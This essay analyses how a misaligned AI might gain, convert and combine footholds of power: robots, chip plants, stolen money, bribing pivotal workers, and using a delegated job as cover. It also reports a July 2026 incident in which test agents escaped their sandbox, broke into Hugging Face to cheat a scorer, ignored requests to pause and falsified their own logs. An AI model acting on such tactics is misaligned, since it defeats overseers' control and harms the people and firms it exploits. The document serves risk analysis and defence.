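The robots already working in factories do narrow jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes trials in which robots made by Aitu separated pieces of fabric with a 97% success rate, for one product and one type of cloth. Another company's robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, against about 18 for a worker, and another robot of that model completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. These are the manufacturers' own figures. Aitu's general manager concedes that its robots cannot run a whole production process without people.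 Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that BMW, which has been testing a humanoid at its South Carolina plant, told the New York Times that the robot was still slower than human workers.

Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' brains, which AI progress could fix, while Lee thinks their bodies fall short too, especially the hands. A human hand can bend in about two dozen ways and has roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Newman (2026) reports in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some robot hands bend in as many as 27 ways and that some fingertips contain thousands of sensors, but no company has made such tiny sensors survive heavy use. No robot hand yet combines human flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability.

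Some evidence also supports Cotra's side. MIT Technology Review found that the most advanced robots are very likely to fail at tasks outside their training data, which is a failure of their software rather than their hardware. It also reported an early sign of improvement, in which a robot almost managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without having trained on that task (*Media Monitor* (2026)). Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs.

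### The cost of repairs

Lee's stronger objection concerns durability. He imagines a robot that works for a week and then goes back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. While people do the repairs, such a robot is merely expensive. If robots have to do them, frequent breakdowns use up the labour that the robots were supposed to provide. Suppose a robot works $T$ hours between breakdowns and each repair takes $R$ hours of robot labour. The share of all robot labour that goes into repairs is then

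$$\frac{R}{T}.$$

As a hypothetical example, if each robot broke down every 100 hours and took 10 hours to repair, robots would spend a tenth of their working time repairing each other, which an AI could easily sustain. If each broke down every 40 hours and took 30 hours to repair, they would spend three-quarters of their time on repairs. The share would be higher in both cases if it included the time robots would need to make spare parts.

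Little public information exists on how long humanoid robots last in daily use, but more should come soon. Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer that listed its shares in November 2026, has contracts to supply 1,000 robots for three years at $100,000 a year each. Black (2026), in *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, points out that the yearly fee is less than the $125,000 that materials alone cost for the previous model. But each robot brings in $300,000 over three years, so the contracts could be profitable if the robots last and rarely need attention. The first deliveries are due in the first half of 2027.

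### Factories with hardly anyone in them

An AI might not need humanoids if ordinary automation could do the same work. At a factory near Mount Fuji, the Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, and parts of the plant have reportedly run for up to 30 days with nobody present. But people designed the production line, and they still supply and service it. Tesla tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 car, fell far behind schedule and removed some of the machinery. In 2018 Elon Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and said humans were underrated.

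Lee expects this pattern to continue. A simple robot bolted to the floor can do most of a task more cheaply than a humanoid, as long as a person brings it parts. Companies would then automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and keep that arrangement as they expand production. Several carmakers seem to agree. Carscoops reports that General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs, and that Ben Armstrong of MIT called humanoids a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The most profitable way to automate may therefore leave an AI dependent on people for a long time, even if it removes most of the jobs.

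### Know-how in chip plants

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and the textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. He argues that thousands of specialists know things nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people even though its plants are already highly automated, with overhead vehicles carrying wafers from machine to machine. In 2023 it postponed production at its first plant in Arizona by a year, blaming a shortage of skilled workers. It then sent experienced staff from Taiwan, who made up about half of the plant's workforce in 2024. By that autumn the plant was reportedly producing a higher share of working chips than similar plants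 in Taiwan. Unwritten know-how can evidently move to a new site within a few years, but TSMC had thousands of experts to teach it.

An AI might have such teachers too. Cotra argues that companies will train AI on specialists' work because demand for chips makes it profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the staff would make a chip plant run much faster, but agrees that building more plants would be profitable and that people will try to automate the work that limits expansion. The incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers. A company that makes one valve for these machines may have little reason to record everything its employees know.

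### How many people an AI would still need

AI would become self-sufficient gradually, by needing fewer and fewer people. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of workers. She can imagine millions of robots doing nearly everything, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee thinks the number of people would stay in the millions at least, because the work that robots can't do is spread all over the world. If a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

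The quartz that Cotra mentions is a good test of his argument. Mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the world's purest quartz. When a hurricane flooded the area in September 2024, the mines closed, and people had to clear roads and restore power and railway lines before normal shipments could resume. The larger producer restarted after about two weeks, and chipmakers had enough stock to carry on. Robots might do that repair work one day, but they would need to be in the area already or be able to reach it over damaged roads.

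Lee's estimate may be too high for an AI that doesn't care about people, because it includes work that keeps a whole modern economy going. AI systems wouldn't need farms, clothes or hospitals themselves, although their human workers would. They could also run for some years on the chips they already had while they learned to make new ones. No one has mapped the supply chain in enough detail to say how many jobs such an AI would still need done, and Cotra wants someone to do so.

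### Whether an AI could do without robots

Cotra sees a second route to self-sufficiency, in which very capable AI systems direct people and robots to do laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Living cells already copy themselves, so the idea breaks no law of physics. Such machines would avoid most of Lee's objections because they would not need hands, elbow motors or Chilean mines.

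Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it might take decades to develop a technology so unlike our own. Nothing observed so far comes close to settling this. The automated laboratories of 2026 improved a recipe for making proteins over six months, with people at hand throughout, which is far short of inventing a new form of industry. Cotra argues that AI may become far more capable than the systems in those laboratories, and that nobody can put the chance of this route very low. An AI that took it would still need human laboratories at first, so their operators' checks on orders and materials would matter a great deal.

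### What to watch for

Cotra and Lee agree on many of the observations that would change their minds. They differ on humanoids, which Lee considers the best early warning. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress, as long as machines took over more of the supply chain.

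| What to watch | Would favour an early date | Would favour a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | Sales keep growing fast while prices and repair costs fall | Sales stall once shows and laboratories have enough |
| Hands | Sensitive hands last for years in daily use | Hands that do well in demonstrations soon wear out |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Robots handle objects they have never trained on | Each new material needs fresh training |
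| Chip plants and power stations | Staff numbers fall while output grows | Each new plant needs as many specialists as the last |

Some of these results should arrive well before 2030. Aitu's general manager expects companies to spend until 2028 proving that robots can do individual jobs, then start combining those jobs on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. That schedule would leave about six years for Cotra's forecast to come true. On present evidence, production is growing fast enough to meet her forecast, but durability and the long list of odd jobs favour Lee. Her date seems to require AI to speed up robotics within the next few years.

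### Human labour as a check on power

As long as an AI needs workers, they can in principle stop it by refusing to work. Lee imagines a society in which an AI makes every important decision and directs people through cameras and earpieces. He thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but hopes people wouldn't accept it.

People have put up with a lot from human rulers. Dutch railway workers kept the trains running for the German occupiers for more than four years, including trains that deported over 100,000 Jews. In September 1944, some 30,000 of them went on strike. The Dutch government in exile had asked all of them at once, the Allied armies seemed close, and the resistance kept paying their wages. Even then, the Germans brought in their own railwaymen for the trains they needed most and blocked food shipments to the western cities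 for several weeks. About 20,000 people died that winter in a famine that also had other causes.

Refusing is dangerous when few others refuse, so each worker has a reason to wait. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that whether a group acts can depend on how many others one person waits for. Suppose that one worker in a hundred will strike alone, a second will join if one person is already on strike, a third if two are, and so on. All hundred end up on strike. If the second worker decides to wait for two others instead, only the first worker strikes. An AI that read a company's messages could look for workers whose decisions matter this much and offer them a pay rise to keep them from striking.

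In some ways, workers could refuse an AI more easily than an army. An AI has no police unless people or robots do that job, so a worker who walked out might lose only their wages. But many workers would not know there was anything to refuse. A quartz miner cannot tell which data centre will use the chips made with that quartz, and an employee who gets instructions from the company's software may see nothing odd in them.

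The check also changes as fewer workers are needed. A few thousand specialists could organise more easily than ten million people, and each would be harder to replace. But they would also be cheaper to win over. Paying 5,000 of them a million dollars each for a year's work would cost an AI $5 billion, less than the $6.3 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026. Cotra particularly worries about this stage because a small number of willing or coerced helpers might then be enough for an AI to take over.

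Withdrawing labour works best against someone who has not yet learned to manage without it. In October 2022, new American rules led equipment suppliers to pull their staff out of YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. YMTC's expansion suffered, but it kept making chips because it had its own engineers. An AI with a few loyal engineers and good records might likewise survive a walkout that would have stopped it a few years earlier.

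### Industry as a foothold

A complete industry that runs without people would be the scarcest foothold, since nobody has one. Its parts are less scarce, because many companies sell robots and human workers will be able to do most of the same jobs for as long as they keep their skills. But control over the supply of robots is already concentrated. Chinese companies made about 97% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, and Black reports that the United States has put Chinese robots on an import ban list. If one company's AI came to run most makers' robots, concentration in software could matter more than who built the robots.

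An AI would find it almost impossible to build such an industry in secret. A large chip plant can use as much electricity as a small city, and even TSMC took more than four years after announcing its Arizona plant to start producing chips there. At any point in those years, people could refuse to sell the AI machinery, stop delivering materials or cut off the power.

The visibility of an industrial foothold would protect people only if they objected to what they saw. An AI has no need to build its own industry if companies are automating theirs for profit. Each step would look like a sensible investment, and the owners would defend it and believe they could reverse it. Agility's latest robot, for example, carries a tablet with an emergency-stop button, but a plant without workers would have nobody nearby to press it.

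Once the industry was complete, the usual ways of taking back a foothold would stop working. A bank could freeze the AI's accounts, but robots that mine, build and repair for each other don't need wages. People would have to cut the power, destroy the machinery or regain control of the software, possibly against robots that resisted. The AI wouldn't need trading partners either, because the same machinery could make more robots, chips or weapons. To keep a walkout possible, a government would therefore need enough people in chip plants and power stations who still knew how to run them, well before anyone could be sure that AI had become self-sufficient.

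## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases compare as follows, taking each foothold as an AI might hold it in late 2026.

| Foothold | Scarcity | Defensibility | Convertibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned money | Low: many others have more | Medium: owners protect a profitable business but can cancel its card | High: most sellers take it without questions |
| Stolen money | Low: sellers have other customers | Medium: issuers can freeze some coins but not others | Medium: helpers take a share, and many sellers ask where it came from |
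| An audience | High for reach, low for persuasive skill | Low: the developer can replace the model overnight | Medium: followers could do almost anything, but strangers have so far done only small favours |
| Access to power or freight systems | Falling for access, high for the ability to stop a service for weeks | Low: using the access reveals it | Low: it works mainly as a threat |
| Control of a scarce product | High: a rival refinery takes years to build | High for China, low for an AI manager | Medium: buyers make concessions, but limited ones |
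| Direction of a laboratory | Low for skill at design, high for a new finding until others have it | Low for access, high for saved knowledge | Low: most findings need trials and a manufacturer |
| Industry without people | Very high: nobody has one | Low during construction, high once complete | Hardly needed: it could make what others have to buy |

The footholds that are easiest to turn into other resources tend to be the easiest for other people to freeze or copy, while those that are hardest to replace tend to yield other resources only through threats or trade. Money from a shop buys almost anything, and Baldwin ranked money among the most widely useful resources, but a bank can freeze it and competitors can earn some too. China's refineries were close to irreplaceable, but China could use them to gain other things only by bargaining with the buyers.

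A plausible reason for the pattern is that strangers readily accept a payment when it comes through a firm they all trust, such as a bank or the issuer of a stablecoin, and that firm can block it. A thief who holds ether avoids the issuer but then has to find a trader. Banknotes are an exception because nobody can freeze them from a distance, but an AI cannot physically keep them itself. A scarce product, by contrast, is hard to sell. Few people want a tonne of dysprosium oxide, and those who do will want to know who is selling it.

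Some footholds don't fit the pattern. A committed follower can do much of what money does, but a bank can't freeze a follower as it can an account. An AI that dispatches freight holds a fairly scarce position and can use it to gain other kinds of power by doing favours, without a threat or an open bargain. An industry that runs without people would be the hardest foothold to replace, and an AI that controlled one would have little need to trade. Seven cases are also too few to establish a rule.

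### How much survives a series of exchanges

Some invented figures show what conversion might cost. Suppose an AI has stolen $100 million in cryptocurrency and wants heavy machinery. It keeps 60% of the money when it changes the coins into ordinary currency, because firms freeze some and traders take a share. It keeps 50% of the rest after paying people to set up accounts and companies, some of whom cheat it. Finally, 40% of what it spends on machinery results in a delivery it can use. The AI ends up with

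$$\$100\text{m} \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = \$12\text{m}$$

of useful power. An AI that started with $100 million in lawful funds might keep 95%, 90% and 80% at the same steps, which would leave $68.4 million. The thief would have to steal $570 million to match it.

The 60% is close to the share of the funds stolen from Binance that nobody had frozen or recovered after four weeks. Theft can still be the better route because of its speed and scale. At the thief's rates, the full $6.3 billion stolen would leave about $756 million.

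Multiplying percentages in this way assumes that each step loses a share of what passes through it, but many steps, such as the delivery of a chip-making machine, either succeed or fail entirely. If the thief's percentages are chances of success, the whole chain has only a 12% chance of working, but the AI may be able to try again. Six independent attempts would give it a 54% chance of at least one success, and one success may be enough if it needs only a single hidden data centre.

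Detection works in the other direction, because it can undo steps that have already succeeded. Police who intercept a delivery can trace the company that ordered it and freeze the account that paid. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance $p$, exposes the whole scheme with chance $d$, and otherwise fails quietly, so that the AI can try again for as long as it likes. Its chance of succeeding before anyone exposes it is

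$$\frac{p}{p+d}.$$

If an AI has a 12% chance of success and a 36% chance of exposure at each attempt, and keeps trying until one or the other happens, it succeeds a quarter of the time. If the chance of exposure falls to 4%, it succeeds three-quarters of the time, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. An AI that usually fails without being noticed can therefore be more dangerous than one that often succeeds but leaves evidence.

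*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives another reason not to multiply factors, which is that their importance depends on the route to a catastrophe. Evidence for one step also doesn't support the rest of the route, and blocking a step may not help much if there is a way around it. For example, a bank that refuses an AI's stolen money wouldn't stop an AI that already runs a refinery.

The percentages can also exceed 100. If an AI buys computers that earn more than they cost, that step increases its resources. Three steps at 120% would turn $100 million into $172.8 million. Much of the disagreement about how far AI power would spread is about whether the typical step loses or adds value.

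### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents spread from one company's computers to another's without paying, persuading or threatening any person. OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

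OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

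The agents' main motive seems to have been to cheat on a test. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. They soon found a way to produce the right answers dishonestly, but they believed the automatic scorer would check their method. They hoped to learn more about the scorer from Hugging Face. The scorer did not check their method, so the attack gained them nothing.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and the credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and data. The agents also got into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. By 19 July they had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though OpenAI says the events did not affect its products or customers' data.

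The attack on Hugging Face had slowed by 13 July, partly because many agents, including the main coordinators, had reached the end of their runs. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company began stopping the tests and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. It later quarantined the internal model and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. OpenAI could have acted sooner, since staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs. Within days of the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to share what it had learned.

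Some observers thought the story made the model sound more rebellious than it was. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* points out that OpenAI had told the model to act like a hacker, and that it might never have got out without a flaw in the test environment. Those are good reasons not to interpret the incident as a bid for power. But the agents' instructions did not cover Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they realised it was out of bounds and unethical. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at one week of activity, so they could not assess everything before and after it.

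The agents used access to some computers to gain access to others. This can be very fast because a computer accepts a valid password from anyone, so there is no person in between who could refuse. The incident is much weaker evidence about spread from one field to another. The agents gained no money, followers or goods, but they had no reason to want any, so the incident doesn't show that they would have failed if they had tried.

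The agents did obtain labour, which normally costs money or takes persuasion. Some recruited others to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. But the team was inefficient. Some agents got in the way of others' work and ignored requests to pause.

### Whether numbers would be enough

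In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He leaves aside why they would want to, and supposes that around 2036 a company builds an AI that can do anything a person could do remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he estimates that the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times Google's workforce and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

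The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions of them. Karnofsky compares this to a planet full of skilled people trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet. Most of us would still find such people threatening even though they had no bodies on Earth.

People could still switch off the computers, so the AI systems would need somewhere safe to run. A human ally might rent the property and own it on paper. Or the AI systems might run on a company's servers while appearing to work hard for it. If such a base gained enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

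In the most plausible version of the argument, the AI systems would have to carry out hardly any of the conversion steps themselves, because people would do it for them. Companies would put AI into offices, vehicles and perhaps weapons because it was profitable, and the systems would mostly behave well until they could win by acting together. Competition between AI companies would not prevent this if their systems cooperated with each other. There might be warnings, but Karnofsky notes that rebels often go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

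The July incident makes parts of this easier to believe. Hundreds of agents cooperated although their developer had tried to keep them apart. Agents also falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, though only in small tests. An AI that used a company's servers for its own ends would need to falsify its records well and for a long time.

But the agents were nearly all copies of one model, and many had the same problem to solve. Rival companies' models might not cooperate as readily. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly broke truces with competing models in Andon Labs' simulation. Having many copies also offers little protection when they all depend on the same company. OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the model instead of tracking down 1,200 agents one by one.

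The economic part of the argument also has a weakness. Several hundred million workers with the same skills would compete with one another and drive down their wages. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this point about AI wages in general. Because people can build more computers fairly quickly, competition might push an AI's earnings down to about what it costs to run. The AI would then have little left to invest, and most of the gains would go to customers and the computers' owners.

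Other critics doubt that society would change as fast as the software. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Both technologies changed almost everything but took time to do so.

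This is a good reply to the idea that a population of new AI systems could buy its way to power within months. A million extra copies would not make courts sit or planning offices approve chip plants any sooner. The reply is less convincing against Karnofsky's scenario, in which people install the AI themselves. If organisations take twenty years to hand their work to AI, the AI still ends up with that work. Slow adoption does give people who are looking for misalignment more time to discover it.

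### Losing influence without a seizure

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs writers and performers. If AI does all this better and more cheaply, organisations that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't, and institutions will have less reason to take account of what people want.

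Changes in one field would then speed up changes in the others. A company with few employees could spend more on lobbying for laws that favour automation. A government that got most of its revenue from such companies would depend less on ordinary taxpayers and might listen to them less. People who relied on AI for news and friendship might not hear about this loss of influence, or might not mind it. Several oil-rich states already work somewhat like this, taxing their citizens lightly and giving them little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy before it found oil.

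In this argument, the conversion steps that seem difficult for a shopkeeping agent or a thief happen without the AI attempting them. People exchange economic power for political power all the time, and AI systems would gain influence as a side effect of decisions that made sense to the people making them. That influence may also be easier to defend than stolen money. A bank can freeze a thief's account without harming itself, but a company that put people back in charge might lose customers to a competitor that kept AI in charge.

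Davidson is unconvinced that much of this would disempower everyone. People would lose their wages, but those who owned the companies would still receive the profits. If AI systems earned significant wages, governments could take more than half in tax. People with money would still decide which films, news and companions were worth paying for. He expects power to become concentrated among a few people, which he considers a different but serious danger.

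Davidson also asks how the people at the top would lose out. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. With truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if researchers had solved the technical problem of aligning AI, the disempowerment of all humans would be about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Because disempowerment would be gradual, people could also study it and respond as it developed.

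As Davidson acknowledges, these replies assume that AI does roughly what its owners want. They are much weaker if the AI is misaligned. An investor whose money is managed by an AI, and who knows only what the AI reports, has less control than legal ownership suggests. A president with an untruthful adviser may not notice a threat. Davidson is more sympathetic to the argument in that case, especially if the AI is only somewhat misaligned and isn't seeking power. But he doubts this would last, because huge numbers of AI systems would be working on alignment and would probably either fix the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

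The critics who expect institutions to set the pace and Kulveit and colleagues both expect AI's influence to grow through ordinary organisations. They disagree mainly over how well those organisations will cope. Kapoor and colleagues regard existing institutions as a source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform. A parliament that takes ten years to change its procedures may be slow to hand decisions to an AI and just as slow to take them back.

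### Seized and delegated footholds

An AI seizes a foothold when it takes something without the owner's consent, such as cryptocurrency from an exchange or access to a power grid. It holds a delegated foothold when people give it a job that comes with power, such as running a shop or choosing experiments. In each of the four fields, delegated footholds look easier to keep than seized ones, because the AI doesn't have to hide them.

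Delegated power is narrower than seized power, because an AI can divert only as much as its employer will overlook, while a thief can spend stolen money on anything a seller will supply. An AI might therefore use delegated power for many small exchanges over a long period, and seized power for a few large ones before anybody can react.

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, people who delegate work to an AI can keep meaningful control if they can overrule it, replace it, and change the institutions that gave it the job. They lose control permanently only when they have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, Andon Labs is in no danger of losing control to Luna. A refinery owner whose engineers have all retired has less control over the refinery's AI, even if the contract still allows the owner to switch it off.

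The most worrying foothold may combine delegation and seizure, with an AI using a delegated position as cover for something it has seized. In Karnofsky's example of a company server farm, the AI would not need to pay rent, buy chips or hire repairmen, because the company would provide all of that in return for what it believed was useful work. In July 2026, OpenAI unknowingly provided the computers for an attack.

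OpenAI noticed within days, but that is only modestly reassuring. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as they mostly tried to conceal things from the automatic scorer. Agents that wanted to stay hidden from the company's staff would probably have been harder to notice.

### Why combinations are more dangerous

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that she worries less about any single route to extreme power than about several together. She was discussing people who use AI to gain power, and she said that outright power grabs, wealth, and damage to society's ability to understand events could reinforce one another.

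One foothold can make another more valuable by supplying what it lacks. In the invented example, the thief lost more at the delivery stage than at any other, keeping only 40%. If it also controlled freight dispatch and could keep 80% because its machines arrived without attracting attention, it would end up with $24 million instead of $12 million. A second stolen fortune would also double the result, but the next purchase would still lose 60% at delivery. Followers would help in a similar way, since they could open accounts without demanding half the money.

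An information foothold may be the most valuable one to combine with others, though it leads to power slowly by itself. Every other foothold is easier to defend if people don't notice the AI using it, or can't agree on what they have noticed. An AI that wrote a company's internal reports could describe its own purchases as routine. Hadshar argues that checks and balances could fail for this reason, even when hardly anyone wants the outcome.

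Each extra foothold is also one more thing for someone to discover. Suppose an AI has four footholds, each has a 10% chance of discovery in a given year, and finding one would lead investigators to the others. The chance that the AI loses all of them within the year is $1-0.9^4$, or about 34%, compared with 10% for an AI with a single foothold. Combining footholds is worth the risk only if the AI gains enough from them before somebody finds one.

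Delegated footholds can combine without any plan. A bank, a freight company and a laboratory might all choose the same model because it was the best available. None would have given it much power or have a reason to ask what the others were using it for. If the copies pursued the same unintended goal, they might help one another without communicating, because each could predict what the others would do. However, their developer could withdraw them all on the same day, provided that the customers could manage without them.

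### What much more capable AI would change

Some of the judgements in the table depend on mistakes that a more capable AI should make less often. The shopkeeping agents lost track of their orders, and the agents in the July attack obstructed one another. More importantly, a more capable AI should be harder to catch. In the earlier example, reducing the chance of exposure from 36% to 4% tripled the AI's chance of success. Defenders will improve as well. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI, and OpenAI is putting far more computing power into monitoring its agents' reasoning.

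AI workers would make money easier to turn into labour. Hadshar points out that even a billionaire has trouble doing this at present. People have particular skills and refuse some kinds of work, organisations become unwieldy as they grow, and new workers take decades to raise. AI workers can do many kinds of job, and anyone with enough computers can make more of them. An AI thief would benefit most. If it could replace most of its unreliable human helpers with copies of itself, and so keep 90% at the second step instead of 50%, it would have $21.6 million instead of $12 million. Delivery would still be the bottleneck until robots could do the work people do now.

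Greater capability would help an AI less with footholds that are limited by things outside the AI, such as who owns an assistant's audience or how quickly engineers can restore power. It might even make some footholds less valuable. If an AI designed a good magnet that needed no dysprosium, China would lose some of its leverage, and so would any AI that ran a dysprosium refinery.

All of these judgements assume that other people have AI systems nearly as good as the misaligned one. Rival persuaders, auditors who check its accounts and engineers who try to replace it all need such systems. Hadshar expects at least fairly large gaps between the leading developers and everyone else, and potentially very large ones if AI systems start building better AI systems in quick succession. An AI that was far ahead could run a refinery in ways that no other model could reproduce, or falsify accounts that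 no other model could check. Its footholds would then be scarcer and easier to defend than they appear in the table, even in fields where they are weak today.
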